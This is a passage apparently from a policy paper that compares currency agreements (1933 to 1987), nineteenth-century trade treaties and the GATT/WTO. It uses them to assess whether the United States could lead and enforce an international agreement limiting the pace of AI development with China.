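Most of the evidence from after 1945 concerns allies. Webb and Krasner point out that the countries that cooperated most closely under American leadership belonged to its military alliances, so they worried less about each other's relative gains. The United States restricted trade that might help the Soviet economy or army, even when this hurt American exporters, and the Soviet Union stayed outside the open economy. If the United States led on AI in the same way, it would bring in Britain, Japan and Europe but leave out the state whose restraint matters most.

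A state is less willing to pay for a rule that also benefits a rival. Suppose the United States receives 40% of the benefit of the AI rule and China receives 25%. If Washington pays the full cost, it ends up with 2 and China with 7.5. In Grieco's formula, where k is the weight a state puts on its rival's advantage, Washington values this outcome at 2 − 5.5k. If k is above about 0.36, Washington would prefer no rule at all, although it would have paid for the rule if the other states had all been friends.

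A rival would also make a poor broker, because it can't carry messages between itself and its opponent. It could broker an agreement among other countries, but its opponent would suspect it of drafting the terms in its own favour.

Rivalry weakens a leading state's role as enforcer most, because an enforcer must first judge who has broken the rule. A state that competes with the accused gains from finding a violation, since it can use the accusation as an excuse to impose export controls or resume racing.

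Suppose China breaks a pace rule in one year out of ten. An honest judge accuses it only in those years, while a judge looking for an excuse accuses it every year. If other governments think there is a 20% chance that the United States is the second kind of judge, they should expect accusations in 28% of years but real violations in only 10%. To them, an American accusation would have about a 36% chance of being true. Few governments would join costly sanctions on those odds, so even an honest accusation might go unanswered.

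Washington could make cooperation more likely by publishing its evidence of hidden projects, but the best evidence may come from spies and satellites whose abilities it wants to keep secret. China would also have to consider that an agreement enforced only by the United States offers no remedy if the United States breaks it.

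## Currency agreements from 1933 to 1987

Some exchange-rate agreements had a dominant state behind them and others did not, so they help to test whether cooperation needs a leader. Each government is tempted to devalue its currency at its neighbours' expense. Eichengreen (2011), in *International Policy Coordination*, notes that economists often model this kind of cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma. That makes it a closer parallel to a rule on the pace of AI development than to a common test protocol.

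The table compares five attempts.

| | Who proposed it | Who bore the cost | What they promised | How cheating would show | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **London, 1933** | The US, then central bankers | Nobody, as the US refused | Steady currencies during a conference | Daily exchange rates | It never began |
| **Tripartite Agreement, 1936** | France | All three members, a little | No devaluing to win exports | Daily exchange rates and gold sales | Three years |
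| **Bretton Woods, 1944** | The US and Britain | Mainly the US, later its allies too | Fixed rates, with the dollar tied to gold | Exchange rates and gold reserves | 27 years |
| **Plaza, 1985** | The US | Mainly Japanese and German exporters | A weaker dollar | Daily exchange rates | Until the dollar had fallen too far, in late 1986 |
| **Louvre, 1987** | Japan and the US | Several governments' budgets | A steady dollar | Exchange rates, and budgets much later | Months |

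### The London conference of 1933

Before the conference, central banks had been competing for gold. Under the gold standard, a central bank promised to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold, so it needed a large stock to make the promise credible. Each bank could attract gold from the others by raising its interest rate. When they all did so, the increases cancelled out, and the high rates worsened the slump. By the end of 1932, France and the United States held nearly 63% of the gold in the world's central banks, according to Eichengreen's 1987 paper. Britain had left the gold standard in 1931, and the United States followed in the spring of 1933.

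Delegates from 65 countries met in London in June 1933. According to *London Economic Conference of 1933*, the United States had offered in May to negotiate a temporary truce between the leading currencies, but France demanded a permanent agreement. Central bankers then worked on a temporary deal at the Bank of England. Six European countries, including France, were still on the gold standard, and *Time* reported that they feared a further fall in the dollar would force them off it.

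The United States would have had to give up the most. EBSCO's *London Economic Conference* attributes President Roosevelt's refusal to his fear that a rising dollar would hurt American exports. A promise to hold the dollar steady would also have limited his freedom to raise domestic prices, which had collapsed in the slump. Roosevelt's *Wireless to the London Conference* (1933) dismissed the deal as a "purely artificial and temporary experiment" that would affect only a few currencies, and said that a sound economy at home mattered more to a nation than its exchange rate. The conference continued for a few more weeks without an agreement on currencies.

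This fits Kindleberger's complaint that the United States was able but unwilling to lead. But Eichengreen's 2011 paper gives several other reasons for the failure. Governments had spent years retaliating against each other's tariffs, the Nazis had just taken power in Germany, and each country blamed foreigners for the slump. There was also no working monetary system left to save. Eichengreen argues that Roosevelt only said openly what many others had already concluded. If so, a president willing to lead might have secured a short truce in the currency markets, but probably not much more.

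### The Tripartite Agreement of 1936

Three years later France wanted to devalue. It had stayed on gold while its competitors' currencies fell, so its exports had become expensive. But if the United States and Britain answered with devaluations of their own, France would gain nothing. French officials therefore asked both governments for a treaty that would commit all three countries to eventual fixed rates. Washington and London refused, and in September the three governments published matching statements instead.

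The United States and Britain accepted a lower franc, and all three governments promised not to devalue merely to win exports. In October they added a way to settle payments. Each would sell the others gold in exchange for its own currency, at a price it could change with 24 hours' notice. Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland joined in November.

Eichengreen, in *International Policy Coordination in Historical Perspective*, treats the agreement as the next attempt at a framework for financial collaboration after the failures of the 1920s. No state clearly led it. The United States had the most gold, but France had asked for the deal and Britain kept the pound free to move. The governments also conceded little. Washington and London gave up a chance to retaliate, and each government risked a small loss if another changed its gold price.

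A government that cheated would have had little time to profit, since the others could respond within about a day. The three economies were also large enough to hurt one another by devaluing, as in Eichengreen's model of two equally large countries.

The agreement lasted until the war in 1939, partly because it required little of its members. The franc fell again in 1937 and 1938, and the other members tolerated it. The members were also all worried about Germany, which stayed outside the agreement. An equally loose agreement on AI would require the United States and China to warn each other before speeding up, without requiring either to slow down.

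### The Keynes and White plans

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to design a postwar monetary system. They worked from two plans, one by John Maynard Keynes for the British Treasury and one by Harry Dexter White for the American Treasury.

Britain feared mass unemployment. It had also paid for much of the war by running up debts in pounds, and it didn't have enough gold to repay them if all its creditors asked at once. Keynes therefore proposed an international clearing union with its own unit of account, the bancor. A country that bought more abroad than it sold would run up an overdraft in bancor, and a country that sold more would build up a balance. The union would charge countries for holding large balances, which would put pressure on creditors as well as debtors to correct the imbalance.

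The United States expected to be the largest creditor by far. Under Keynes's plan, other countries could have drawn a combined $23 billion, so in principle the United States might have shipped that much in goods and received only bancor in return. White's plan limited the American contribution to $2 billion, and his fund would have had $5 billion in total, compared with $26 billion under Keynes's plan. White's fund would also have decided whether to lend, whereas Keynes wanted members to draw on their overdrafts as they chose.

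The final agreement created the International Monetary Fund (IMF) with $8.8 billion and limited the American obligation to $2.75 billion. The American limit had moved less than 4% of the way from White's figure to Keynes's. The other countries needed American goods, gold and loans, and they could not make Congress lend more than it wanted to.

Britain did much better on the rules for exchange rates. The Americans first wanted the fund to be able to veto any change, then proposed requiring approval from 80% of its members. In the end, a country could devalue to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the agreement did not define. The Americans had also wanted members to abolish all controls on exchanging currency soon after the war. Britain won the right to keep controls on movements of capital, which protected it from a sudden rush to convert pounds.

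In his 1987 paper, Eichengreen writes that these concessions would be surprising if a dominant state simply dictated terms. But the United States also needed an agreement, and wanted it before the war ended. Enemy countries were absent and occupied allies were barely involved, so it had little opportunity to play other governments off against Britain. Britain still had the second-largest economy and could speak for many other countries with similar problems. The United States was therefore powerful enough to decide how much it would pay, but it had to bargain over much of the rest.

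### Why the Soviet Union stayed out

The Soviet Union was the only major future rival of the United States at the conference. Its delegates negotiated hard over its quota, which determined how much a country paid in and could borrow, and obtained $1.2 billion, the third-largest after the American and British quotas. The other delegations also accepted a clause that let a member change its currency's official value without approval if the change didn't affect international transactions, which suited the Soviet Union because the state handled all its foreign trade. The Soviet delegation signed the conference's Final Act, which did not commit its government to join. The Soviet government let the deadline for founding members pass at the end of 1945 and never ratified the agreement.

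Historians give several reasons. Members had to report their gold reserves and trade figures, which Stalin's government treated as state secrets, and to pay part of their quota in gold. The rules on exchange rates offered little to an economy in which the state set prices and controlled trade. Moscow had also hoped for a large American loan for reconstruction, which had not arrived. Soviet documents published in the 1990s support the last explanation. Some officials had recommended joining, partly in the hope of credits, but the foreign ministry advised that joining without credits would look like giving in to American pressure. Relations between the wartime allies were also worsening, so it is difficult to tell which reason was decisive.

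Similar objections could arise in talks on AI. A rule on the pace of development would require China to reveal where its chips are and what they are used for, which is at least as sensitive as the size of its gold reserves. China might also see little benefit in joining unless the United States offered something China wanted, such as access to advanced chips.

The monetary system worked without the Soviet Union. Members could keep the system's loans for themselves, and the Soviet economy traded too little with theirs to upset their exchange rates. A rule on the pace of AI development can't work without China, because if China stayed out and kept advancing, the members would lose much of the safety they hoped to gain, and the United States would have good reason to leave.

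### How the dollar's link to gold failed

Under the system that followed Bretton Woods, other countries fixed their currencies against the dollar or gold, and the United States promised to sell foreign governments gold at $35 an ounce. This promise was credible at first. By 1949, according to Eichengreen's 1987 paper, the United States had gold worth six times the dollars that foreign governments held.

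The United States also paid generously to get the system working. Between 1948 and 1952, the Marshall Plan gave Europe $11.6 billion, more than four times the maximum American obligation to the IMF. Washington tolerated European and Japanese discrimination against American goods, although its own exporters lost sales. It made the aid conditional on a joint European spending plan, and used $350 million of it to support a payments union that let European countries trade with each other again. Of the five cases, this is the best example of a leader paying for cooperation.

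Exchange rates were easy to monitor, but the IMF had little power over large members. When Britain devalued in 1949, it gave the IMF too little notice to review the decision. The system survived this breach, and probably would have survived many others, because the dollar's link to gold did not depend on the pound.

The growth of world trade posed a greater danger to the system. As trade expanded, other countries needed larger reserves, and gold production was too slow to provide them. They held dollars instead, but each additional dollar was another claim on the same stock of American gold. The economist Robert Triffin had warned of this problem as early as 1947. From 1965, foreign governments' dollar claims exceeded the value of American gold reserves, so the United States could no longer have redeemed them all in gold.

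The United States' allies helped to delay the crisis. At the start of the 1960s, several European countries formed the Gold Pool with the United States and agreed to cover some of its gold losses. By the end of 1962, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had also agreed to exchange currencies worth $2 billion with eight foreign central banks. France, however, converted about $300 million of its reserves into gold in 1965 and complained that other countries' willingness to hold dollars let Americans buy foreign companies and fight in Vietnam on credit.

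After Britain devalued again in 1967, speculators bet that the dollar would be next. The Gold Pool sold $3 billion of gold in about four months to defend the official price. The United States supplied $2.2 billion of it, and its partners supplied the rest, a little over a quarter. The partners could have made an easy profit by keeping their gold and waiting for the price to rise. Eichengreen accepts that American pressure influenced them but thinks they were also willing to pay something to preserve the system.

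Governments found it harder to replace the system than to support it. Britain wanted the IMF to issue a new reserve asset, while France preferred a system based purely on gold, at a higher price. Governments agreed on a version of the British idea in 1967, but the IMF did not issue the asset until 1970, too late to help.

The United States could have kept gold at $35 an ounce for longer by raising interest rates or cutting spending, at the risk of higher unemployment. It could also have raised the gold price, but this might have led people to expect further increases and demand still more gold. In August 1971 President Nixon stopped selling gold to foreign governments. According to Eichengreen's 2011 paper, the immediate trigger was a request from the Bank of England to convert some of its dollars into gold.

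Nixon also imposed a 10% surcharge on imports to make other countries raise their currencies against the dollar. They raised them by an average of 8% in December, but the new rates collapsed in the spring of 1973. Eichengreen thinks the surcharge won concessions but damaged the goodwill that later negotiations needed. The United States had kept the most important promise in the system for as long as doing so required little sacrifice. When it stopped, no other government could force it to continue. The system worked as intended for less than the 27 years between the conference and Nixon's decision to stop, since the main European currencies became freely convertible for trade only at the end of 1958.

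### The Plaza Accord of 1985

By the early 1980s the major currencies floated, and high interest rates and large tax cuts in the United States had drawn money into the country and pushed up the dollar. American manufacturers struggled to compete, and many asked Congress for protection. In March 1985 the Senate voted 92–0 for a resolution urging retaliation against Japan's trade practices.

On 22 September 1985 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain, known as the G5, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They announced that they wanted other currencies to rise against the dollar in an orderly way and would cooperate to encourage this. An unpublished working paper for the meeting set a target of a 10–12% fall in the dollar and allowed for sales of up to $18 billion over six weeks. They and other central banks sold about $10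 billion. That was small compared with the nearly $200 billion a day that traders in London, New York and Tokyo exchanged by 1986.

Congress gave the American negotiators much of their leverage. Japan and Germany could accept a weaker dollar, which would hurt their exporters, or risk tariffs that might hurt them more. The threat was believable partly because the administration did not control Congress and could honestly say that it might be unable to stop a tariff bill. The threat caused less resentment at the time than Nixon's surcharge had, because the other governments could negotiate before facing any penalty.

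Economists dispute whether the accord lowered the dollar, which had peaked in February 1985, seven months before the meeting. Feldstein found in *New Evidence on the Effects of Exchange Rate Intervention* that the dollar generally fell no faster in the nine months after Plaza than it had between the start of its decline that spring and the meeting. Some economists think the dollar had been in a bubble that was already bursting.

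There are also good reasons to think the Plaza Accord mattered. Cross (1985), in *Treasury and Federal Reserve Foreign Exchange Operations*, reported that the dollar had been rising again for a time in August and early September, and that it dropped sharply after the announcement. It lost about 4% on the first day. The dollar also fell much faster against the yen after the accord than before it, going from about 260 yen in February 1985 to 240 just before the accord, and then to less than 170 by June 1986.

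Judgements of the Plaza Accord also depend on the starting date. In January 1985 the G5's *Announcement by G-5 Ministers and Governors* (1985) had already committed the same five countries to work towards more stable exchange markets, and Germany then sold large amounts of dollars. The economist Jeffrey Frankel, in a retrospective for the accord's thirtieth anniversary, treats it as part of a broader change in American policy that was already under way. On that view, the dollar's fall before September is partly evidence for cooperation rather than against it.

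Frankel's case is persuasive for the change in policy as a whole, but less so for the September meeting alone. As Eichengreen points out, governments made few changes to their actual policies. The accord probably worked, as far as it did, by convincing traders that Washington now wanted a weaker dollar. The market was also already moving in the direction governments wanted, an advantage that a rule on the pace of AI development would lack.

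The effects on Japan are the most controversial. The strong yen hurt its exporters, and the government responded with low interest rates and extra spending. Many people blame these policies for the rise in share and land prices that ended in a crash and a decade of weak growth. Jiji Press' *40 Years after Plaza Accord, Japan Still at Mercy of Forex Swings* (2025) traces even Japan's recent inflation partly to policies shaped by fear of a strong yen.

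Eichengreen doubts that Plaza and the later Louvre Accord did so much damage. He attributes the bubble mainly to changes in Japanese finance. Large companies had begun to raise money by selling securities, so banks looked for other customers and lent heavily against property, and regulators failed to stop them. Japan's exports held up fairly well, and in his view growth stayed weak because the authorities mishandled the banking crisis and then let prices fall. This explanation is more complete than one based only on the yen. But the simpler account still has political influence. Chinese commentators often cite Plaza as a warning about what happens to a country that gives in to American economic demands, and they could easily make the same argument against a limit on AI.

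### The Louvre Accord of 1987

By late 1986 the dollar had fallen so far that Japanese and German exporters were in trouble, and this time the pressure for a deal came from outside the United States. American and Japanese officials first agreed in San Francisco that the United States would support the dollar if Japan increased public spending. In February 1987 the G5 and Canada met at the Louvre in Paris and agreed to stabilize the dollar "around current levels". Japan promised to spend more, Germany and others promised to cut taxes, and the United States promised to reduce its budget deficit.

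Observers could easily check whether the dollar was steady, but not whether each government had done its share. The ministers discussed narrow ranges for the dollar in private but did not publish them, so outsiders could not tell when a currency had moved too far. Taxes and spending depend on legislatures, and a finance minister who misses a target can blame the legislature or the economy.

The United States bought dollars heavily, as it had agreed, but the dollar kept falling for much of the year. In October the American Treasury secretary, James Baker, publicly criticized Germany for letting interest rates rise. Stock markets crashed a few days later. The dollar fell from about 153 yen at the time of the Louvre meeting to about 120 by the end of the year. It steadied in 1988, though Eichengreen questions how much official statements contributed.

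### How much the leader explains

Eichengreen concluded in 1987 that the presence of a dominant economy helps explain the gold standard before 1914, the early years of Bretton Woods and some of the instability between the wars. But he found that much of the evidence didn't fit this explanation. The only time one country had enough of a lead to rescue the others largely by itself was just after the Second World War. By the 1960s, a group of ten rich countries was organizing rescues together when currencies came under pressure.

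Britain had needed help even at the height of its financial power. In 1890 the threatened collapse of Barings, a London bank, put the Bank of England's gold at risk. The Bank of England borrowed £3 million in gold from the Bank of France and another £1.5 million from Russia. Both countries were Britain's imperial rivals, so this is better evidence for cooperation between rivals than anything from Bretton Woods. Both had an interest in helping, since a crisis in London would have damaged trade and finance across Europe. However, the loans were small and did not change the military balance.

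Eichengreen also argued that a new monetary system should not rest on one country's dominance, because dominance doesn't last. The history of the $35 link supports him. By supplying the dollars that other countries needed, the United States gradually made its promise impossible to keep. An AI agreement that relied on an American lead in chips would have a similar weakness if the agreement, or the export controls behind it, encouraged other countries to make their own chips.

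In his 2011 paper, he explains success differently. He thinks monetary cooperation is most likely when the issue is technical, when institutions for handling it already exist, when governments want to preserve an arrangement rather than create one, and when they are on good terms generally. The Gold Pool largely met all four conditions, while the London conference met none. He drew the conditions from this same history, so the fit doesn't test them independently. If they hold, the two governments are more likely to agree on a shared method of testing AI models, which specialists could work out, than on a limit on pace, which affects everything they are competing for.

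Apart from the Soviet Union, the most important governments in the postwar cases were American allies. West Germany and Japan relied on American troops for their defence, so they had a strong reason to hold dollars and to accept a stronger currency when Washington insisted. France relied on the United States less, and left NATO's military command in 1966, a year after it began converting its dollars into gold. China doesn't depend on American protection, so Washington could threaten it with tariffs or withhold chips, but couldn't use military protection as leverage.

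Currency agreements were also unusually easy to monitor, because anyone could check the price of a dollar in yen every day without inspections. A government that devalued could win export orders for a while, but its partners could see the devaluation and respond with their own, and no devaluation could permanently stop a rival from competing. A secret AI training run has no public price to reveal it, and the government behind it may hope that others will discover it too late for a response to matter.

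## Trade agreements from 1860 to the World Trade Organization

Tariffs are almost as visible as exchange rates, and governments have long maintained trade agreements without a higher authority. In trade, unlike in currencies, the United States, the leading state since 1945, let a future rival into the system. It later disabled the system's highest court, while most other members tried to keep appeals going.

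### How trade rules make cooperation repeatable

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) took effect in 1948 with 23 signatories, according to the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s *World Trade Report 2007*. The WTO took over GATT's rules in 1995 and had 166 members by 2024.

Members cut tariffs in exchange for cuts by others. Each reduced tariff becomes a "binding", a maximum the country promises not to exceed. Most economists think a country gains from cutting its own tariffs even if others keep theirs, but producers who compete with imports lobby hard against cuts. Exchanging cuts gives exporters a reason to lobby for cuts at home.

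Under most-favoured-nation treatment, a member that lowers a tariff for one member must lower it for all of them. Otherwise Japan could win a concession from Canada by cutting its tariff on Canadian wheat, then offer Australia an even lower tariff and make Canada's deal nearly worthless. The drawback is that some countries benefit from cuts without giving anything in return.

Escape clauses let a government break a promise openly. If a surge of imports seriously harms an industry, the government can raise the tariff for a few years, though it may have to compensate the exporters. A separate exception lets a member take any action it "considers necessary" for its essential security.

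Finally, a member that wins a dispute may retaliate if the loser doesn't comply. The retaliation must be about as large as the harm, which keeps a dispute over steel from becoming a general trade war. The WTO tells members which responses are legitimate, but it collects no fines. The members do the punishing themselves, as in the repeated games described earlier.

### A tariff breach and its answer

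Suppose countries A and B have each promised to keep tariffs at 5%. B sells A steel worth $100 million a year, and A sells B whisky worth the same. A then raises its steel tariff to 25%, and B's steel sales to A fall to $60 million a year. A's government values the help to its steelmakers at $10 million a year, after allowing for the higher prices that builders pay.

B complains, and the case takes two years. If A still refuses to comply, B may block $40 million of A's exports a year, so B raises its tariff on whisky until A's sales fall by that much. A's government values the distillers' loss at 14 a year, which leaves it 4 a year worse off than if it had kept its promise.

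| Value to A's government | Years 1–2 | Each later year | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A complies when it loses the case** | 10 a year | 0 | 20 |
| **A never complies** | 10 a year | −4 | −12 |

Retaliation gives country A a good reason to return to the rule, but not to obey it from the start, because WTO remedies normally don't cover past losses. A could gain 20 by cheating until it lost the case. It might still obey if it feared that country B would refuse the next deal, or that other countries would cheat in the same way.

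The United States came close to this pattern in 2002, when President George W. Bush used the escape clause to impose tariffs of up to 30% on steel. WTO judges found that he hadn't met the conditions, and the European Union (EU) prepared duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including oranges from Florida, an important state in the next election. Although the United States was the WTO's most powerful member, the threat worked, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003, after about 20 months and before the EU imposed the duties.

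### The treaty of 1860 and its copies

In January 1860 Britain and France signed the Cobden–Chevalier treaty, prepared by the British politician Richard Cobden and the French economist Michel Chevalier. Britain abolished its tariffs on most French manufactured goods and cut its tariffs on wine. France replaced its bans on many British goods with tariffs of no more than 30%. The two countries were military rivals, and Britain was planning forts against a possible French invasion.

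Within a few years of its 1860 treaty with Britain, France signed similar treaties with Belgium, the German customs union, Italy, Switzerland and others. Most-favoured-nation clauses linked these treaties, so a tariff cut that one country won soon applied to the rest. Hegemonic stability theory would explain this spread of tariff cuts by Britain's position as the strongest economy of the time.

McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, accepts that Britain dominated but finds that its behaviour generally didn't fit the theory. Britain had repealed its grain tariffs in 1846 without asking for anything in return, and it extended its 1860 tariff cuts to every country, so it had little left with which to reward countries that opened their markets or punish those that didn't.

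France had more leverage because it kept higher tariffs for countries without a treaty, which put Belgian and German exporters at a disadvantage against British ones until their own governments made a deal. Britain had also begun to favour open trade in the 1780s, before it dominated, partly because Adam Smith's ideas had persuaded the Earl of Shelburne, a leading minister. *Before Hegemony* (Lacher and Germann, 2012) summarizes a wider criticism that the theory doesn't show how Britain's economic weight shaped relations between states.

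The treaties may also have achieved less than textbooks claim. Accominotti and Flandreau (2008), in *Bilateral treaties and the most-favored-nation clause*, used new data on nineteenth-century trade and found that the treaties came at the end of a period in which countries had been cutting tariffs on their own. They found that the treaties raised exports of some of the goods they covered, but not trade overall. Krasner counted these decades as a success for the theory because Britain was rising and trade was opening, but British power doesn't seem to have opened other countries' markets.

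### The American law of 1934 and the GATT

In 1930 Congress raised American tariffs with the Smoot–Hawley Act, and several trading partners retaliated. Congress had long set tariffs product by product, with members trading votes to protect industries in their districts. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the president cut tariffs by up to half in return for cuts abroad, without a vote in Congress on each agreement. By 1945 the United States had made agreements with 27 countries.

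The United States was no stronger in 1934 than in 1930, but a different party had taken power, and the new law moved tariff decisions from Congress to the president, who had more reason to consider exporters across the whole country. In 1860, Napoleon III had similarly used his power over treaties to bypass a legislature that favoured protection. These cases support Kindleberger's distinction between the ability and the willingness to lead, and suggest that willingness depends partly on which branch of government decides.

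The GATT of 1947 is a better case for leadership. The United States had by far the largest economy and offered substantial tariff cuts. But as at Bretton Woods, it couldn't dictate all the terms. It wanted Britain to abolish the lower tariffs it gave to its empire, but Britain kept most of them. Negotiators meant the GATT as a stopgap, but it lasted almost half a century because Congress never approved the International Trade Organization that was supposed to administer the rules.

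The Soviet Union stayed out of the GATT. Czechoslovakia had joined before the communists took power there in 1948, and in 1951 the United States obtained permission to suspend its obligations to that country under the agreement. The system did not have to accommodate the main rival of the United States, its leader, until much later.

### Admitting China

China joined the WTO in December 2001, after 15 years of negotiation. Its economy was then about an eighth the size of America's. Supporters in Washington expected large gains for American exporters, and many hoped that trade would also make China more liberal. Congress agreed in 2000 to end its annual review of China's most-favoured-nation status, giving up a regular chance to apply pressure.

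China made large concessions to join the WTO. It promised to reduce its average tariff on industrial goods to about 9%, open banking and other services to foreign companies, and remove most export taxes. For 12 years, other members could restrict surges in Chinese imports under a looser test than they applied to each other. For 15 years, they could use prices from other countries to judge whether Chinese exports were unfairly cheap. The WTO also reviewed China's compliance every year for the first eight years.

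Tariffs were easier to check than the practices the United States later complained about, which were China's subsidies, state-owned companies, theft of intellectual property and pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology. A low-rate loan from a state bank may be a subsidy, but outsiders need the bank's records to prove it. When complainants could point to a clear promise, China often complied. It dropped its export quotas on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, after losing a case in 2014.

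China also objected that the United States and the EU still treated it as a non-market economy after the 15 years had passed, and it challenged the tariffs President Trump imposed from 2018. A WTO panel ruled against some of these tariffs in 2020, and the United States appealed to a court that by then had too few judges to hear the case. China did the same in 2023, after losing a case about its retaliation against American steel tariffs. The two countries now settle tariff disputes mostly between themselves, as in their truce of 2026.

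The United States had the most leverage before China joined the WTO, but negotiators had to write the terms without knowing how the Chinese economy would develop. By the time the special restrictions expired, China was the world's largest exporter of goods and much harder to pressure. A similar problem would arise if an AI agreement offered China chips in exchange for accepting rules on today's models. China would keep the chips, and the rules might barely cover the models it later trained with them.

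### Whether the institution increased trade

Trade grew after 1948, but incomes also increased and transport became cheaper, so the growth alone doesn't prove that the GATT caused it. In *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?*, Rose (2004) tried to separate these causes using data on 175 countries over more than 50 years. He used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and features such as a common language. He checked whether pairs of GATT or WTO members traded more than the model predicted.

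His main estimate was that two members traded about 4% less than two outsiders, with a margin of error from about 13% less to 6% more. He tried many other versions of the model and found little sign of an effect. By contrast, the special low tariffs that rich countries offer to poorer ones were associated with more than twice as much trade.

In a companion study, Rose found that hardly any of 64 measures of trade policy were consistently related to membership in the GATT or WTO. *Does the World Trade Organization Actually Promote World Trade?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the example of Mexico, whose tariffs averaged 6.4% of the value of imports when it joined the GATT in 1986 and 7.1% five years later. The GATT often admitted countries that were fairly closed to trade and allowed them to stay that way.

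Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz (2007), in *Institutions in International Relations*, objected that formal membership is the wrong thing to count. Many colonies had GATT rights and duties through the countries that ruled them, and often kept them after independence without formally joining. Other countries took part provisionally. Rose's comparison group of non-members therefore included many countries that the rules applied to.

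Counting countries that have GATT rights as outsiders makes the effect of those rights on trade look smaller than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries with GATT rights trade 140 with each other and two without them trade 100, so the true effect is 40%. If half the pairs that a researcher counts as outsiders actually have GATT rights, the supposed outsiders average 120 and the effect appears to be 17%. If three-quarters have them, it appears to be 8%.

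Using data on pairs of countries since 1946, Goldstein and her co-authors reclassified countries by whether they had rights and duties under the GATT, and included other trade agreements that countries made alongside it. They found that the GATT and WTO had substantially increased trade. Their classification is the better test of whether the rules work, because a rule can affect any country that has to follow it. But misclassifying countries can only shrink a measured effect, not erase it, so their other changes to the analysis must also have affected the result. Neither study can easily measure one likely benefit, the prevention of tariff wars, because peace between large traders also helps outsiders.

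### After the leader withdrew its support

Until 1995 a country that lost a GATT dispute could block the ruling. The United States pushed to end this veto, and other members asked for an appeals court in return. The resulting Appellate Body had seven judges, with three hearing each case. The United States came to believe the judges were inventing obligations. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge in 2016, and the first Trump administration blocked all later appointments. On 10 December 2019 the court was left with too few judges to hear a case.

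A government that loses a WTO dispute can now appeal "into the void". The appeal never ends, and the ruling can't take effect until it does, so the winner never gets permission to retaliate. *Institutional innovation in response to backlash* (Pelc, 2024) counts 18 such appeals, eight of them by the United States.

The other members have not persuaded the United States to let the vacancies on the Appellate Body be filled. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, made the 102nd proposal to fill them. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States refused again, citing 56 examples of judges exceeding their powers. At the same meeting it opposed Brazil's request for a panel on new American tariffs of 25% and 12.5%. Brazil can get its panel by asking a second time, but if it wins, the United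 States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case.

In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and 12 other WTO members created a substitute for the paralysed appeal court, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They promised to use arbitration for appeals in disputes with each other, under a WTO provision that almost nobody had used before. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each case and aim to finish within 90 days. Their award is binding without a vote by the full membership, so the United States can't block it.

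Cambodia joined the MPIA, a WTO arbitration scheme, in September 2026. The scheme then had 62 members, counting the EU's 27 countries separately, with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. Japan and Britain have also joined. The United States, India, Indonesia and South Korea are not among the participants listed in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026). Indonesia has nevertheless agreed with the EU to include appeal arbitration in the procedure for a palm oil dispute, according to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods*.

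Arbitrators under the arrangement had decided only two appeals by March 2026. The first, in December 2022, concerned the EU's challenge to Colombia's duties on frozen fries. When International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Some MPIA Updates* (2025) appeared, that dispute was about whether Colombia was complying. The second appeal concerned China's enforcement of intellectual property rights, including whether WTO rules restrict what a member does about rights in other countries. China took part in binding arbitration against a major competitor, which is some evidence that it will accept outside judgment when the stakes are commercial.

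The arrangement may be working despite its small number of cases, since members may settle or avoid breaking rules because an appeal would no longer protect them. Pelc compared trade measures between pairs of countries and found signs that participants imposed fewer harmful measures on each other and that the effect grew over time. His evidence is early, and countries that join may already be more willing to cooperate. He also found that countries tended to join when they had many measures by other members to challenge. The United States has little to gain by that standard, which may explain its lack of interest in repairing the court.

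The result is mixed evidence for hegemonic stability theory. Other states preserved much of an institution that its founder was trying to disable, which the strongest version of the theory can't easily explain. But they preserved it only among themselves, and nobody has restored binding appeals against the United States. Repair doesn't look close either. In late October 2026 the WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, complained that reform talks were moving "much more slowly than we'd like", according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026).

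Pelc contrasts the arrangement with another European attempt to work around the United States. After the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, the EU set up a payments channel that avoided the dollar, but it failed, largely because European banks feared American punishment. An AI agreement without the United States would probably depend on American chips, cloud services or models, which the US government could withhold, whereas trade arbitration needs only lawyers and the parties' consent.

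### What carries over to AI rules

Escape clauses would be useful in an AI agreement. Suppose a country under cyberattack believes that only a model above the agreed limit could repair its networks in time. Without a legal way to train that model, its government must either accept the damage or cheat. With an escape clause, it could give notice, admit inspectors and let its rival take an equivalent step. Finke's exit after extraordinary events is more drastic, because the member leaves the agreement. But a broad security exception like the WTO's would be a mistake, because almost everything about frontier AI affects security, so each government could excuse itself from any rule it disliked.

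Graduated retaliation also makes sense for small breaches. If a country failed to declare 1,000 chips, its rival could hold back test results or a chip shipment until inspectors had counted the undeclared chips, and the rest of the agreement could continue. But retaliating in kind works less well here than it does with tariffs. If one country trained a forbidden model and its rival trained another, they would restore the balance between them but increase the danger for everyone.

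The main difference is that a government can reverse a tariff. Steel exporters lost sales for 20 months, but they could compete again when Bush lifted the duties. A country that ends a forbidden training run can delete the model, but its researchers still know what they learned, and if the model has already given it a decisive lead, no later penalty will matter. Trade litigation is also far too slow. In Gan's main case, deterrence fails once a follower needs less than about seven months to catch up. An AI agreement would need a rule that suspected work stops within days, while inspectors investigate. Each side would then have to trust the other not to delay its work with false accusations.

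## Bank capital rules as a safety standard among competitors

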